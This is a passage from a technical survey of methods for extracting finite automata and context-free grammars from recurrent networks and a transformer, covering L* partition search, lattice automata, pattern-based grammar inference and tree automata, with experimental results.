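| In order of length, 3,000 words | 5.25 | 5,078 s |
| In order of length, 5,000 words | 4.21 | 6,549 s |

An error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ means outputs were typically off by about 0.02, so the extracted automata were accurate. But using the hidden states gave no advantage over trying words in order for about the same time.

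The second experiment used networks trained only on words in which each letter occurs in a single unbroken run, such as aabccc. On these networks, regression with M = 2 had the lowest average error, although the 5,000-word search was more accurate in three of the eight settings. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from words unlike the training data, because the network's behaviour on such words is arbitrary.

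Another experiment used a network trained on a weighted version of balanced parentheses. The extracted automaton handled one level of nesting with M = 5 and two levels with M = 15. The method's practical benefit may be speed, since the weighted automata from the first two experiments computed their outputs about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

### Large alphabets

The partition search computes a transition for every letter from every cell it expands, so it is slow on large alphabets and cannot work on infinite ones. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* labels transitions with intervals to handle networks that read real numbers. It learns from recorded runs of the network and makes no queries.

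The user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes. The program then arranges the runs in a tree and stores a box for each state of the tree, containing the hidden states the network reached there. It merges states that have the same label and similar boxes. The boxes serve as cells, but the program has no hypothesis to compare them with, so it has no conflict test. If two runs with the same sequence of classes get different labels, the program can detect that the input classes are too coarse, but the user then has to supply finer ones.

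The test languages were the Tomita grammars and versions of them over the numbers from −10 to 10, in which negative numbers replace 0s and all others replace 1s. All the extracted automata agreed fully with their networks, and none had more than four states. But only the sign of each number matters in these languages, so dividing the inputs by sign reduces the problem to a two-letter alphabet. The paper compares its method with Merrill and Tsilivis's earlier state-merging algorithm but not with the partition search, so it is unclear whether its method or the partition search would do better on a large finite alphabet.

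### Grammars from the sequence of hypotheses

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, but a context-free grammar can describe them. Yellin and Weiss find such a grammar from the successive hypotheses that L* produces, without changing the partition search.

For aⁿbⁿ, an early hypothesis might accept only ab, the next ab and aabb, and the one after that aaabbb as well. Each new hypothesis inserts the same piece, a path that reads a and then b, into the middle of the previous piece. Yellin and Weiss call such a piece a pattern. If the same insertion can continue without limit, the sequence of hypotheses describes all of aⁿbⁿ, and the program can write the language as a grammar with two rules, Z → ab and Z → aZb.

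To find the rules, the program traverses each hypothesis in parallel with the next one and marks the states of the later hypothesis that have no counterpart in the earlier one. These new states form the inserted pattern. The program then identifies the older pattern that the new one attaches to and records the insertion as a rule. Yellin and Weiss prove that if a minimal set of such rules generates the sequence, this procedure finds that set.

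In practice, the hypotheses L* produces include the network's mistakes. Yellin and Weiss found that wrong patterns rarely repeat, so they count how often L* inserts each pattern and discard those it inserts only once. The results were much worse without this filter, and a stricter filter often removed correct patterns.

The search also sometimes accepted a hypothesis too early, especially when the patterns were several letters long. If the abstraction had only one state, Yellin and Weiss split it along ten hidden dimensions without waiting for a conflict. If that failed, they sampled words from the network, although a long sample could add many patterns at once and make them hard to separate.

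The method was tested on 15 languages, using small LSTM language models with two layers of 10 hidden units. The grammar was correct for ten languages, partly correct for one and wrong for four. For aⁿbⁿ, the extraction produced 18 hypotheses, and the program found the pattern ab 16 times. It also recovered the languages of balanced brackets with two and four kinds of bracket, but only partly recovered the one with three.

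All four failures involved a choice between strings, at least one of which had several letters, such as an opening bracket that could be written as either "ab" or "c". The method succeeded when each bracket was a single fixed string, even if that string had five letters. L* may learn the alternatives at different times, which would make the inserted patterns incomplete.

By design, the resulting grammar allows unlimited nesting, whereas a network's accuracy declines as words become more deeply nested. The grammar is therefore useful for recovering the language a network was meant to learn, but not for finding the network's errors.

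### Grammars from trees

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn a grammar directly. The languages they consider are visibly pushdown, meaning each letter has a fixed role as an opening bracket, a closing bracket or neither. Palindromes do not form such a language, as Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) noted in a comment on the ICGI 2020 conference website. A letter in the first half of a palindrome must match the same letter in the second half, so it would have to be both an opening and a closing bracket.

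Barbot and colleagues write each balanced word as a tree whose branches follow the nesting of its brackets. A version of L* for trees then learns a tree automaton, which computes each node's state from the states of its branches, and the program converts this automaton into a grammar. They search for counterexamples by combining random sampling with A*, which always continues from the candidate with the best score. According to da Silva and Yovine, this A* search runs over the network's internal states, so it replaces exploring cells and requires a recurrent network. Barbot and colleagues report good preliminary results on networks from earlier studies.

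In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine replaced the A* search with their random sampling of trees. The method then only tests whether the model and the hypothesis give a sampled tree the same label. It therefore needs no hidden states or cells, works on any model that accepts or rejects words, and keeps the statistical guarantee of random sampling.

The drawback of sampling is that nothing steers it towards rare errors. Da Silva and Yovine did not run sampling and the A* search on the same networks, so it is unknown how many counterexamples the A* search would find that sampling misses.

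When L* queries a tree that does not represent a balanced word, the original program answers "reject" without running the model, so it cannot learn that a model accepts unbalanced words. A newer version runs the model on these words and returns the model's answer to L*.

The change made no difference on exact recognisers for the 15 languages that Barbot and colleagues used. The recognisers rejected the unbalanced word in all 24,228 such queries, and both versions learned the same grammars.

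A transformer trained on balanced brackets gave a very different result. The transformer was slow to run, so da Silva and Yovine raised the error tolerance from 0.5% to 5%. With the original rule, learning ended after 136 membership queries and produced a two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. Of these queries, 78 were about unbalanced words, and a separate check found that the transformer accepted the word in 33 of those 78.

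With the new rule, the transformer accepted the word in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about unbalanced words. These counts don't give an error rate, because several trees can represent the same word and L* does not choose its queries at random. The tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53. The grammar still accepted only balanced words, because the conversion from tree automaton to grammar discards everything else, so anyone who looked only at the grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned balanced brackets perfectly.
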